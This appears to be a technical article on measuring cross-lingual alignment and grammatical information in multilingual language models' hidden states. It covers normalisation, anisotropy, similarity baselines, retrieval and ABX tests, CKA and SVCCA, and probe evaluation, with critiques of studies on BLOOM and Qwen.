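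It's best to test this in the installed version. *model output tracing*, a page in the library's documentation, describes a newer mechanism that collects hidden states through hooks, so the list's contents could change between releases. The library also returns a separate "last hidden state", which for Qwen2 comes after the normalisation. If the final entry of the list is identical to it, that entry is normalised too. The two don't match in every model, according to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*.

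### A sudden change in the average

This may explain the plot that Kakarla and colleagues interpret as degradation, in which BLOOM's average hidden-state value falls to −1.0 at layer 25. If they used Hugging Face's list, only the last point comes after the final normalisation. A LayerNorm sets the average of every vector to exactly 0 before applying the weights g and constants b, so the average of the stored vector depends on g and b. If the constants average −1 and the weights are roughly equal, the stored average will be close to −1.0 whatever the text.

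This is an inference from the code. It may explain only part of the fall, because Kakarla and colleagues describe a decline from layer 20 to layer 25, and the final normalisation can affect only the last entry. A researcher could test it by hooking the output of layer 24 and comparing its average before and after the normalisation.

Even if the normalisation has nothing to do with it, the average doesn't measure information. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and a model produced these vectors for two singular and two plural nouns:

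| | Singular | Plural | Average of all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−2, −1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (2, 1) | 0 |
| Subtract 1 from every number | (−3, −2), (1, −2) | (−3, 0), (1, 0) | −1 |
| Then multiply by 10 | (−30, −20), (10, −20) | (−30, 0), (10, 0) | −10 |

In all three rows, a linear probe can separate singular from plural without error by testing whether the second number is above a threshold, which is 0 in the first row, −1 in the second and −10 in the third. In general, if every vector is shifted by c, a probe with weights w and constant b gives the same answers when its constant becomes b − w · c. If every vector is multiplied by 10, dividing the weights by 10 keeps the answers the same.

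However, many probes penalise large weights, so rescaling can change their scores unless the researcher first standardises each dimension. LayerNorm also divides each token's vector by a different number, so it can remove information that was present only in the vector's length. To show that the last layer had lost information about number, Kakarla and colleagues would have needed to find that a probe was less accurate on new examples there.

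Cosines are less robust. The cosine between (−2, −1) and (−2, 1) is 0.60 before the shift and 0.83 after it. The last point of a layer-by-layer similarity curve is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier points. The same problem may affect a result by Wang and colleagues, who find that the dimensions carrying grammatical features overlap much less between languages at BLOOM-560m's last hidden layer. They attribute this to next-token training, which is plausible, but the normalisation also rescales the dimensions there. Kim and Lee avoid the inconsistency by applying a LayerNorm at every layer before the probe.

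### Unusually large activations

In many Transformers, a few dimensions take values far larger in magnitude than the rest, sometimes at almost every token and sometimes mainly at the first. An average over dimensions can't show this, because an average of −1.0 over 2,048 dimensions could mean that every value is −1, or that one is −2,048 and the others are 0.

Large values can dominate a pooled vector. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and in one dimension the first token has the value 1,000 while the other nine have 1. The mean in that dimension is about 101, and almost all of it comes from a token that can't attend to the rest of the sentence. If the pooled vectors of two unrelated sentences both have 100 in that dimension, and their remaining parts have length 10 and are at right angles, their cosine is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99. This is one source of anisotropy, the tendency of a model's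 vectors to point in similar directions regardless of what the text means.

You can usually find the problem with two measurements at each layer. The first is the typical length of the hidden state at each token position, which shows whether the first token stands out. The second is the share of each vector's squared length that comes from its few largest dimensions. In the example above, a single dimension accounts for 99% of the squared length.

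If either is extreme, the researcher should repeat the analysis without the first token, and then with each dimension standardised using only the training examples. If a result disappears, it came largely from the outliers. The researcher should make these changes to the saved vectors, not inside the running model, because changing the large values there may stop the model from working properly.

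### What to report

To make an extraction repeatable, a study should state:

- the exact model and size, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned version, and the numerical precision
- the version of the software library
- the corpus and its version, the number of sentences in each language, and who or what translated them
- any prompt or special tokens added to the text, and how words were matched to tokens
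- the maximum length, the side of the padding, and whether pooling excludes padding
- the pooling rule for words and for sentences, including any other tokens left out
- whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, and whether the last hidden state comes after the final normalisation
- any standardisation or removal of dimensions, and the data used to calculate it.

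## Measuring whether translations get similar vectors

A model that represents meaning independently of language should give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. But similarity scores are easy to misread, because vectors can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v with d dimensions is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (|u| · |v|),

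where |u| is the length of u. Vectors that point in opposite directions score −1, and multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change the score.

Most language models are anisotropic, meaning their vectors point in some directions more often than others, so unrelated sentences score much higher than the 0 or so they would score if the directions were evenly spread. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words and subtracted it from other scores as a baseline. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared 5,000 random pairs of hidden states in each of 21 models. At the layers where languages seemed to share most, the average cosine was 0.86 in BLOOM-560M, 0.95 in BLOOM-7.1B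 and 0.99 in Qwen3-8B.

The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum over their dimensions, with dimension i contributing uᵢvᵢ / (|u| · |v|). *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate this sum for any two tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a common vector of length 4 and an individual vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. Each sentence vector then has length √(16 + 1) = √17.

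If two sentences are unrelated, their individual parts are at right angles and contribute nothing, so the cosine is 16/17 ≈ 0.94. If they are translations whose individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, the cosine is 16.5/17 ≈ 0.97. Subtracting the common part changes these scores to 0 and 0.5, which widens the gap between them from 0.03 to 0.5.

With a common part of length c and individual parts whose cosine is r, the formula is

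cos = (c² + r) / (c² + 1).

A raw score therefore depends on two unknowns, and only r has anything to do with what the sentences say.

### Rereading the 2025 study's curves

Kakarla and colleagues interpret BLOOM's scores of 0.92–0.95 for Hindi and Tamil in the first layers as "strong initial semantic alignment", and the later fall as a loss of useful representations. They report no scores for mismatched pairs, such as an English sentence and the Hindi translation of a different sentence. Without those scores, the curves support neither claim, because a common part of length 4.4 would give even unrelated sentences a score of 0.95.

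The fall is just as ambiguous. The next table uses invented common parts to reproduce three of the study's scores. In every row, the individual parts of a sentence and its translation have a cosine of 0.5, so the amount of shared meaning stays the same.

| Score to reproduce | Common parts | Mismatched pair | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, first layers | length 3, same direction as in English | 0.90 | 0.95 |
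| Hindi, last layers | length 0.75, same direction as in English | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, first layers | length 3, at 60° to the English one | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Hindi's fall from 0.95 to 0.68 could come entirely from a shrinking common part. The gap between translations and mismatched pairs would then grow from 0.05 to 0.32, making them easier to tell apart. Arabic could score 0.50 where Hindi scores 0.95 just because Arabic vectors as a group lie in a different direction. These are only possibilities, and someone would have to score mismatched pairs at each layer to find out what happened in BLOOM-1.7B.

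Qwen2's higher scores in the last layers have the same problem. If Qwen2 is more anisotropic there than BLOOM, it would score higher without aligning the languages any better.

### Other explanations for the scores

Longer sentences can have higher cosines, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the differences between them. Suppose each token vector has a common part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and the individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the common part. In the mean of T tokens, the common part keeps its length and the individual part shrinks to 3/√T. Two unrelated sentences of 9 tokens then have a cosine of 0.5, and two of 36 tokens have a cosine of 0.8. Real tokens in a sentence are related to each other, so the effect should be weaker, but it could still matter if the Hindi pairs were longer than the Arabic ones.

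Shared tokens such as digits, punctuation and names in Latin letters also raise the cosine, especially in early layers. Word form affects the cosine even within one language. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of words used in the same sense. Having the same word form raised the cosine by 0.056, and each doubling of a word's frequency lowered it by about 0.01.

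Script is a less obvious candidate, since Hindi, Tamil and Arabic all use scripts other than the Latin one. But the tokens of each script could have their own common direction, and Arabic's could lie further from that of English. Each of these explanations predicts something different:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Script | add Urdu, which is close to Hindi but uses a form of the Arabic script | Urdu scores like Arabic, not like Hindi |
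| Shared tokens | leave out tokens that occur in both sentences before pooling | Hindi and Tamil scores fall towards those of Arabic |
| Sentence length | select pairs with the same number of tokens in every language | the gap between languages shrinks |
| Different kinds of text | use the same sentences in all the languages | the gap between languages shrinks |
| Shared meaning | add mismatched pairs of the same length | translations score well above them |

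The low Arabic scores seem most likely to come from the choice of text or the extraction method. *LinguaMap* found no such gap between Arabic and Hindi in the middle layers of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM. It would be odd for a smaller model with the same training data to have a severe problem with Arabic and none with Tamil.

### Correcting the cosine

The simplest correction is a mismatched-pair baseline. The researcher pairs each English sentence with the translation of another sentence, ideally one of similar length, and calculates

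gap = average cosine of translations − average cosine of mismatched pairs.

In the worked example, the gap is 0.03. A positive gap shows that the vectors reflect something specific to the sentence, but the size of the gap also depends on the common part. A gap of 0.03 in one layer and 0.25 in another could therefore come from the same r. In the example, dividing the gap by 1 minus the baseline removes this dependence and gives r: (0.97 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.5.

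The division fails when languages have different common parts. In the Arabic row above, it gives 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.09, although r is still 0.5. Centring by language fixes this by subtracting the average English vector from every English sentence vector and the average Arabic vector from every Arabic one. If the individual parts average to zero, all three rows then score 0 for mismatched pairs and 0.5 for translations.

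Centring also removes a real difference between the languages, a shift that may cause a probe fitted on uncentred English vectors to fail on Arabic ones. The averages should come from the same sentences in each language, or subtracting them will also remove differences in topic. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that random pairs of centred vectors have an average cosine near 0 however the vectors are distributed. A low average after centring therefore doesn't show that the vectors use all directions evenly, and a few dimensions may still dominate.

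### Translation retrieval

Another approach is to use only the ranking of the cosines. The researcher compares each English sentence with N candidate sentences in the other language, exactly one of which is its translation:

retrieval accuracy = (English sentences whose nearest candidate is their translation) / (all English sentences).

Guessing gives 1/N. In the worked example accuracy is 100%, because 0.97 beats 0.94 every time, however large the common part is.

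Some vectors are close to almost everything, though, so they come up as the nearest match too often. A common correction, the ratio margin, divides cos(x, y) by the average cosine of x and y with their nearest neighbours in the other language. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) used it to test Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the generation after Qwen2, in 1,190 directions between 35 languages. Average accuracy stayed below 50% and was highest in the middle layers, where it also correlated with performance on other tasks.

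Retrieval accuracy falls as the number of candidates, N, grows, so results from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. Accuracy also depends on what the candidates contain. For example, a sentence that mentions "2008" is easy to find if only one candidate contains that number. Running the same test at layer 0, or with character overlap instead of hidden states, shows how much of the accuracy comes from clues like this.

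### ABX tests

An ABX test reduces retrieval to a choice between two candidates. For a test of meaning, X is a sentence, A is its translation, and B is a different sentence in the same language as A. A triplet scores 1 if X is nearer to A than to B and 0 otherwise:

score(A, B, X) = 1 if d(X, A) < d(X, B), else 0,

where d is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine. The result is the average over many triplets, and chance is 0.5. Because A and B are in the same language, neither benefits from that language's common direction. A test of language instead makes A a different sentence in X's language and B the translation of A.

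de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, ran both tests on XLM-R, an encoder model, in 36 languages. They used about 100,000 triplets for each of 630 language pairs. In the finished model, scores for meaning started lower, rose quickly over the first layers and dipped slightly in the last. Scores for language were highest in the lower layers and rose again at the end. Over the course of training, scores for meaning improved steadily.

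The meaning scores correlated with retrieval accuracy at 0.77, which suggests that the two methods measure much the same thing. But the scores didn't predict accuracy in natural language inference, named entity recognition or part-of-speech tagging. The study didn't include decoder-only models such as BLOOM, so XLM-R's results may not hold for them. The test would be easy to apply to these models because it needs no training.

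ABX is much easier than retrieval because it has only two candidates. If a translation beats a random wrong sentence 99% of the time, and these comparisons are independent, it beats all 99 wrong sentences in a pool of 100 only 37% of the time (0.99⁹⁹). A random B is also usually about a different topic, so a model could score well by recognising topics. A harder test would use a B that differs from A in one important word.

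### Comparing whole spaces: CKA and SVCCA

Some measures compare the arrangement of all the sentences in one language with their arrangement in another. Put the English vectors in a matrix X and the translations in a matrix Y, with one sentence per row in the same order, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is high when pairs of sentences that are similar in English are also similar in translation. Rotating all the Hindi vectors together doesn't change it, so CKA can be 1 even if every Hindi sentence is at right angles to its English translation. That is useful for comparing structure, but it doesn't show that translations get similar vectors.

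CKA hardly distinguished the models that Holmström and colleagues tested. Scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. OPT-6.7B, a model trained mostly on English, scored 0.58, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.63. CKA's correlation with how well models transferred from English to other languages was only 0.14. Holmström and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the direction that all vectors share. But the standard CKA formula subtracts the mean, so a few directions with very large variance seem a likelier cause.

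SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has two steps. The researcher first keeps the k directions that account for most of the variance in each language, often 90% or more. The second step finds the linear combinations of these directions that correlate best between the languages, and averages their correlations:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_k) / k.

This can match languages that store the same information in different directions, but with too few sentences it finds matches in noise. In a bachelor's thesis, *Analyzing Multilingual Representations in Large Language Models*, Zuo (2024) kept 780 directions for 1,012 sentences, and two sets of random numbers scored 82.0%. Each direction is a list of 1,012 numbers, one per sentence, and two 780-dimensional subspaces of a 1,012-dimensional space must overlap in at least 780 + 780 − 1,012 = 548 dimensions. The correlation in each of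 those is exactly 1, so the score can't fall below 548/780, or about 70%, whatever the vectors contain.

Zuo's scores for LLaMA-2 are just above this noise. Six high-resource languages averaged 87.8% with one another, and five low-resource languages averaged 84.5%. A better design would use many more sentences than directions, or fit the combinations on some sentences and measure the correlations on others.

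Keeping too few directions can also lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that a model no longer distinguishes languages. In BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions contained 98% of the variance at the layer where one measure of sharing between languages peaked. At such layers, a probe couldn't distinguish the languages using the high-variance directions, but reached 96–99% accuracy using the ones that this measure discarded.

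They recommend interlingual local overlap (ILO), which measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages. It correlated with transfer at 0.90 and was the only one of four measures to pass all their controls, including a comparison within model families. But ILO ignores which sentences are translations of each other, so commas clustering with commas from other languages could raise it. This makes it better evidence that vectors from different languages mix than that translations get similar vectors. The ten languages tested didn't include Hindi, Tamil or Swahili.

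### Layers and training in BLOOM

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024) applied a mismatched-pair baseline to BLOOM in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*. They used 100 Bible verses in nine languages, including Arabic and Hindi. They compared activations inside the feed-forward step, averaged over tokens, rather than hidden states. In BLOOM-7.1B, the gap between translations and mismatched verses was largest in the middle layers and smaller in the first and last layers. The gap also grew during training and with model size, across five sizes including BLOOM-1.7B.

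The gap's size depends on anisotropy, which also varies by layer. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) found that anisotropy in decoder models, including four sizes of BLOOM, was highest in the middle layers. A large common part in the vectors from those layers would shrink the gap, so anisotropy probably doesn't explain the peak, assuming feed-forward activations behave like hidden states. The small sample of well-known religious text is a more serious limitation, because BLOOM may have seen many of the translations in training.

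Other measures also give higher scores in the middle layers. Zuo's SVCCA scores for the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM were higher there and fell from layer 16 onwards. Holmström and colleagues found that ILO rose towards the middle and fell towards the output in BLOOM models with at least a billion parameters, and in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a 2025 model. But the raw cosines that Kakarla and colleagues reported for Hindi and Tamil in BLOOM-1.7B peak in the first layers. The first point on their curve may also be layer 0, which contains no context. Their conclusion that BLOOM encodes general semantics early is therefore based on the least reliable part of the curve.

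In Zuo's comparison with LLaMA-2, Arabic was more similar to English, French and Chinese in BLOOM, while German and Russian were less similar to them. This fits BLOOM's training data, ROOTS, which contains a lot of Arabic but no listed German or Russian. Tokenisation could also contribute, since BLOOM's tokenizer produced 31,481 Arabic tokens for the same sentences that LLaMA-2's split into 107,276, almost one per character.

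Holmström and colleagues say sharing emerges abruptly. In BLOOM-1.1B, ILO and another sharing measure jumped between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. But the study had only 30 checkpoints across five BLOOM sizes, so a gradual rise over those 90,000 steps could look the same. BLOOM-560M showed no such jump during pre-training, but its ILO rose from 0.25 to 0.37 after instruction tuning.

### High- and low-resource languages in newer models

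In *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, Sakajo and colleagues tested newer models on 997 sentences. In the middle layers of Gemma3 4B and Qwen3 8B, the cosine similarity with English was close to 0.9 for every language, including Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar that Qwen3 8B can barely translate. Qwen3 8B scored 36.9 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, when translating from German into English, and 3.6 from Jinghpaw.

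They conclude that multilingual models align the abstract meaning of sentences across languages, but that differences remain in how the tokens of a sentence relate to each other. A cosine of 0.9 between translations doesn't support the claim about meaning without a comparison to mismatched pairs. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, random pairs of hidden states in Qwen3-8B had a mean cosine of 0.99. Those hidden states weren't averaged over sentences, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 0.9 is clearly not high for such a model.

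To measure the remaining differences, Sakajo and colleagues linked the tokens of each sentence into a tree, favouring links between tokens with similar hidden states. They then counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn the English tree into the other language's tree, and divided this count by the number of tokens in the longer sentence. In Gemma3 and Qwen3, German, Japanese, Chinese and Indonesian were relatively close to English. Aranese (a variety of Occitan), Guarani and Jinghpaw were further away, in that order.

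Token counts alone could produce this pattern. Each insertion or deletion changes the size of a tree by one token, so the distance is at least the difference in length divided by the longer length. The table gives this minimum for Gemma3 4B, calculated from the published average lengths.

| Language | Tokens per sentence | Minimum distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 27.0 | – |
| Chinese | 29.4 | 0.08 |
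| Indonesian | 30.6 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 32.3 | 0.17 |
| German | 35.1 | 0.23 |
| Aranese | 45.9 | 0.41 |
| Guarani | 51.1 | 0.47 |
| Jinghpaw | 54.5 | 0.51 |

The minimum separates the same two groups and puts the three low-resource languages in the same order. Sakajo and colleagues also found no such separation in Olmo3 7B, an English-centred model, and report longer token sequences for low-resource languages only in the multilingual models. The low-resource languages may still have a different internal structure, but to show this, the researchers would need to compare sentences with equal numbers of tokens, or subtract the distance between mismatched sentences of the same lengths.

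### Training a model to give translations similar vectors

A base model with low similarity scores can still contain the information needed to match sentences, because next-token prediction doesn't reward it for giving similar sentences similar vectors. Contrastive fine-tuning trains the model to do this by raising the cosine between matching texts and lowering it between non-matching texts in the same batch.

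Le Scao and colleagues released two BLOOM models fine-tuned in this way. SGPT-BLOOM-7.1B-msmarco achieved the best results of its time on several tests of classification and sentence similarity. SGPT-BLOOM-1.7B-nli did significantly worse, which they attribute to its smaller size and shorter fine-tuning on a much smaller dataset. *LACoS-BLOOM* (2023) fine-tuned several sizes of BLOOM on the same inference data. The average score for English sentence similarity rose from 44 at 560 million parameters to 59 at 1.1 billion and 62 at 7.1 billion, so most of the gain came between the two smallest models.

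The larger SGPT model does much better on languages BLOOM was trained on. *MTEB* (2022), a benchmark for text embeddings, reports the correlation between the model's cosines and human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100. When one sentence in each pair was English, the score was 80 for French and 78 for Spanish and for Arabic. For languages not listed in ROOTS, it was 59 for German, 52 for Italian, 46 for Dutch and 12 for Turkish. The Arabic score makes it unlikely that BLOOM has general difficulty with Arabic meaning, though this model is larger than BLOOM-1.7B and was fine-tuned.

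These models are now mainly of historical interest. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) cites newer multilingual embedding models such as Llama-embed-nemotron-8b and jina-embeddings-v5-text. A model trained to match translations is the better choice for that task, but finding out what BLOOM-1.7B learned from next-token prediction requires measuring the base model, because contrastive fine-tuning changes the similarities between vectors.

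## Training probes for grammatical features and sentence structure

A sentence and its translation can have very similar vectors even if neither vector records whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether the vectors record a particular grammatical property, a researcher needs labelled examples and a probe. Kakarla and colleagues trained no probes on BLOOM-1.7B, but Le Scao and colleagues, who built the model, did. They published scores for 17 languages in 2022, though the scores are harder to interpret than their summary suggests.

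### The logistic-regression probe

A logistic-regression probe for number outputs p = σ(w · h + b), the probability of a plural subject. Training adjusts w and b to make this loss as small as possible:

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ|w|²

N is the number of training examples, and yᵢ is 1 if example i is plural and 0 if it is singular. The first part is the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Before averaging, a plural example adds 0.11 if the probe gives it p = 0.9 and 2.30 if p = 0.1.

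The second part, λ|w|², penalises large weights, which is called regularisation. It matters because BLOOM-1.7B's hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, and a flat boundary in that many dimensions can separate almost any 2,049 examples, whatever their labels. A probe trained on 1,500 sentences could therefore fit random labels perfectly. Once a boundary separates the training examples, doubling w and b lowers the cross-entropy further, so the weights would keep growing without a penalty. The researcher tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best on a separate validation set.

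Serikov and colleagues, whose framework BLOOM's builders used, trained their own probes with AdamW for ten passes over the data. AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Stopping after ten passes also limits how far the weights can grow.

### From a treebank to a test score

A treebank is a collection of sentences with grammatical annotation. In Universal Dependencies, each word has its own line, which gives its dictionary form (the lemma), its part of speech, features such as Number=Plur, and the word it depends on. Le Scao and colleagues give "Still, there are questions left unanswered" as a plural example in English, and *Todavía quedan preguntas sin responder* ("There are still unanswered questions") as one in Spanish. A clean version of the experiment has five steps:

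1. Find the subject of each sentence's main verb and read its number from the annotation. Leave out sentences that have no subject noun.
2. Run the frozen model on each sentence and save the subject's vector at every layer.
3. Divide the examples into training, validation and test sets.
4. At each layer, train probes with several values of λ and keep the one that does best on the validation set.
5. Score that probe once on the test set, then repeat everything in the other language.

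If the English probe does well on the test set at layer 12, and controls rule out simpler explanations, then a probe can decode grammatical number from that layer in English. A higher score in Spanish wouldn't necessarily mean that the model represents number better in Spanish, because Spanish has more clues to number. In the example above, the plural verb *quedan* comes before its subject, so the vector at *preguntas* can contain the number of both words. In "The scheme makes money", nothing before "scheme" indicates its number.

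The labels in the BLOOM study are less clean than these. Serikov and colleagues wrote a converter that turned Universal Dependencies into 1,927 labelled datasets, one for each feature in each language. If several words in a sentence carry the same feature, the converter takes the value from the word closest to the root of the parse tree, whatever its grammatical role. In "That too was stopped", the root "stopped" is annotated for tense but not number. "That" and "was" both depend directly on the root, and both are singular, so either word gives the same label. In "The dogs chased the cat", the two nouns are also equally close to the root, but only "dogs" is plural, so the number label might describe the object. In Spanish, the number label can come from the verb alone, as with *Eligió* ("He or she chose"), which needs no separate subject.

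### Keeping the forms of a word together

If *questions* appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe on the noun's vector can classify the test example correctly by memorizing that this word is plural. Even the context-free vectors of layer 0 are enough for this.

Separating identical forms doesn't solve the problem for every feature. Spanish *chica* ("girl") and *chicas* are both feminine, and their vectors are probably similar, so a gender probe that has memorised one is likely to classify the other correctly without having learned anything general about gender. Because of the same similarity, a number probe that has memorised *chica* as singular may misclassify *chicas*. All forms of a word should therefore go on the same side of the split.

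Universal Dependencies lists each word's lemma, which makes it easy to split the data by lemma. The researcher can assign, say, 70% of the subject lemmas to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, and then put each sentence in the same set as its subject's lemma. Le Scao and colleagues kept the original Universal Dependencies splits, which separate sentences but allow the same word to appear in more than one set. A probe on a whole-sentence vector can also rely on frequent words such as *are* and *las*, which will occur in both the training and test sets however the data is split.

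### Why researchers report F1, and what it can miss

Singular subjects are usually more common than plural ones, so a method that always answers "singular" can have high accuracy. For a class with precision P and recall R, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a test set has 320 singular and 80 plural subjects, and a probe correctly classifies 300 of the singular and 60 of the plural subjects. The table compares the probe with two methods that ignore the text. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, while macro F1 counts them equally.

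| Method | Accuracy | F1, singular | F1, plural | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Always "singular" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Both Serikov and colleagues and Le Scao and colleagues chose weighted F1 because most of their tasks had uneven classes. But it only partly fixes the problem, since always answering "singular" still scores 0.71. If the most common value makes up a share m of the test examples, always choosing it gives

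weighted F1 = 2m² / (1 + m),

however many other values there are. In a two-way task, this beats random guessing once m is above about 0.65. A study that reports weighted F1 therefore needs this majority-class baseline as well as a random one. Macro F1 would be a better main score.

Without a baseline, researchers can describe probe accuracies inconsistently. Serikov and colleagues give an example from probes that predict sentence length. One group said accuracies of 69.5–96.2% in BERT showed that the information was "somehow" represented, while another called 38–51% in an older type of network "solid performance".

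### Named entities: one prediction per token

A named-entity probe follows the same procedure, but makes a prediction for every token. For CoNLL-2003, it has separate weights for each of the five labels (four kinds of name and "outside any name") and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(label k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ).

The probe for BLOOM-1.7B has 5 × 2,049 = 10,245 adjustable numbers. Most words are not part of a name, so accuracy would again be misleading. The usual score is F1 over whole names, which counts "New York" as correct only if the probe finds both words and the right type. Each name should also appear in only one of the training and test sets, or the probe can memorise that "Paris" is a place.

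Causal attention puts a decoder-only model at a disadvantage in classifying names. When the model processes "Washington" in "Washington Post reporters", it hasn't yet processed "Post", so the vector for "Washington" can't distinguish the newspaper from the city. Classifying each name from its last token avoids part of the problem, but it requires marking where each name ends beforehand.

Finding where names are may be easier than finding their type. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues trained a small model on the early layers of language models to detect mentions of entities. It found 93% of the mentions in 13 benchmarks without training on them. They estimated its precision at 90%, using another language model as the judge. Their detector has up to 300,000 parameters, far more than a linear probe, so its results don't show that a linear probe would be enough. But its success on early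 layers makes it less plausible that sensitivity to names arises mainly near the output, as Kakarla and colleagues claimed.

### BLOOM's own probing study

Le Scao and colleagues probed BLOOM-1.7B, which they call BLOOM-1B7, and the full 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. They tested for 38 morphosyntactic features across 17 languages from seven families, though no language has all 38. Their probe was a logistic regression on one vector per sentence. They chose this probe because it is less able than a more flexible one to learn arbitrary labels.

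The table shows weighted F1, averaged over layers, the features available in each language, and three training runs. The baselines are random guessing and logistic regressions on counts of short sequences of words or tokens. The tokens come from SentencePiece, a tokenizer unrelated to BLOOM's.

| Language | BLOOM-1B7 | BLOOM (176B) | Random | Word counts | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
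| Urdu | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Basque | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Portuguese | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Arabic | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Catalan | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Indonesian | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Bambara | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
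| Hindi | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| French | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Wolof | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Yoruba | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bengali | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

The paper concludes that both models outperform the count baselines. This is true for BLOOM-1B7 in every language except Bengali, where token counts score 0.76 and the model's vectors score 0.42. The larger model also scores below word counts in Tamil, and below random guessing in Chinese and Yoruba.

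We may not learn much about BLOOM from Bengali, because Universal Dependencies has only a few dozen Bengali sentences. A probe with 2,049 parameters can fit so few examples in many different ways, and a single test sentence can change the score a lot. The authors attribute low scores on other small treebanks partly to how much related text the model had seen, but the same caution applies to those scores.

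The count baselines look broken. In 10 of the 17 languages, every count baseline scores below random guessing. In Chinese, token counts score 0.03, so the classifier is wrong almost every time. A mismatch between the training and test labels seems more likely than a lack of useful information, since a classifier without useful information could still choose the most common value, but only the code could confirm this. Beating these baselines is therefore weak evidence that BLOOM's vectors contain grammatical information.

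The paper doesn't report a majority-class baseline, which would have been more informative. By the formula above, always choosing the most common value would match BLOOM-1B7's 0.57 in English if that value made up 70% of the examples in each task. Matching its 0.75 in Urdu would take 83%. Many features could easily be that unevenly distributed.

The results by feature suggest that uneven label frequencies affected the scores. Both models did well on mood and person in every language, moderately on number, numeral type and voice, and generally worse on other features. The paper suggests that this is because mood and person have similar values across languages, whereas the set of cases varies. But most written sentences are also in the indicative mood and the third person. A method that ignored the text and always guessed the most common value would therefore do well on mood and person, and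 badly on case wherever no single value dominates.

### Why did the smaller model score higher?

BLOOM-1B7 outscores the full model in 15 languages, ties with it in English and scores lower in Bengali. It averages 0.61 over all 17 languages, compared with 0.56 for the full model, and Le Scao and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. They suggest that the larger model may generalise worse over grammar in these languages. This would be surprising, because *Holmes*, a benchmark built from more than 200 probing datasets, tested over 50 language models and found that linguistic competence rises with model size.

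The larger model's vectors could also be harder to probe. They have 14,336 dimensions, seven times as many as BLOOM-1B7's, but the number of labelled sentences was the same for both models. A probe with seven times as many weights overfits more easily, particularly in languages with small treebanks.

Averaging over layers could have the same effect. The full BLOOM has 70 layers. Suppose a probe decodes grammatical number with an F1 of 0.9 in 15 of a small model's 25 layers and in 25 of a large model's 70, and scores 0.5 in the rest. The small model then averages 0.74 and the large one 0.64, even though their best scores are the same and the large model has more layers in which number is decodable. An average also can't show where in the model a feature becomes decodable. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the analysis of separate layers to future work.

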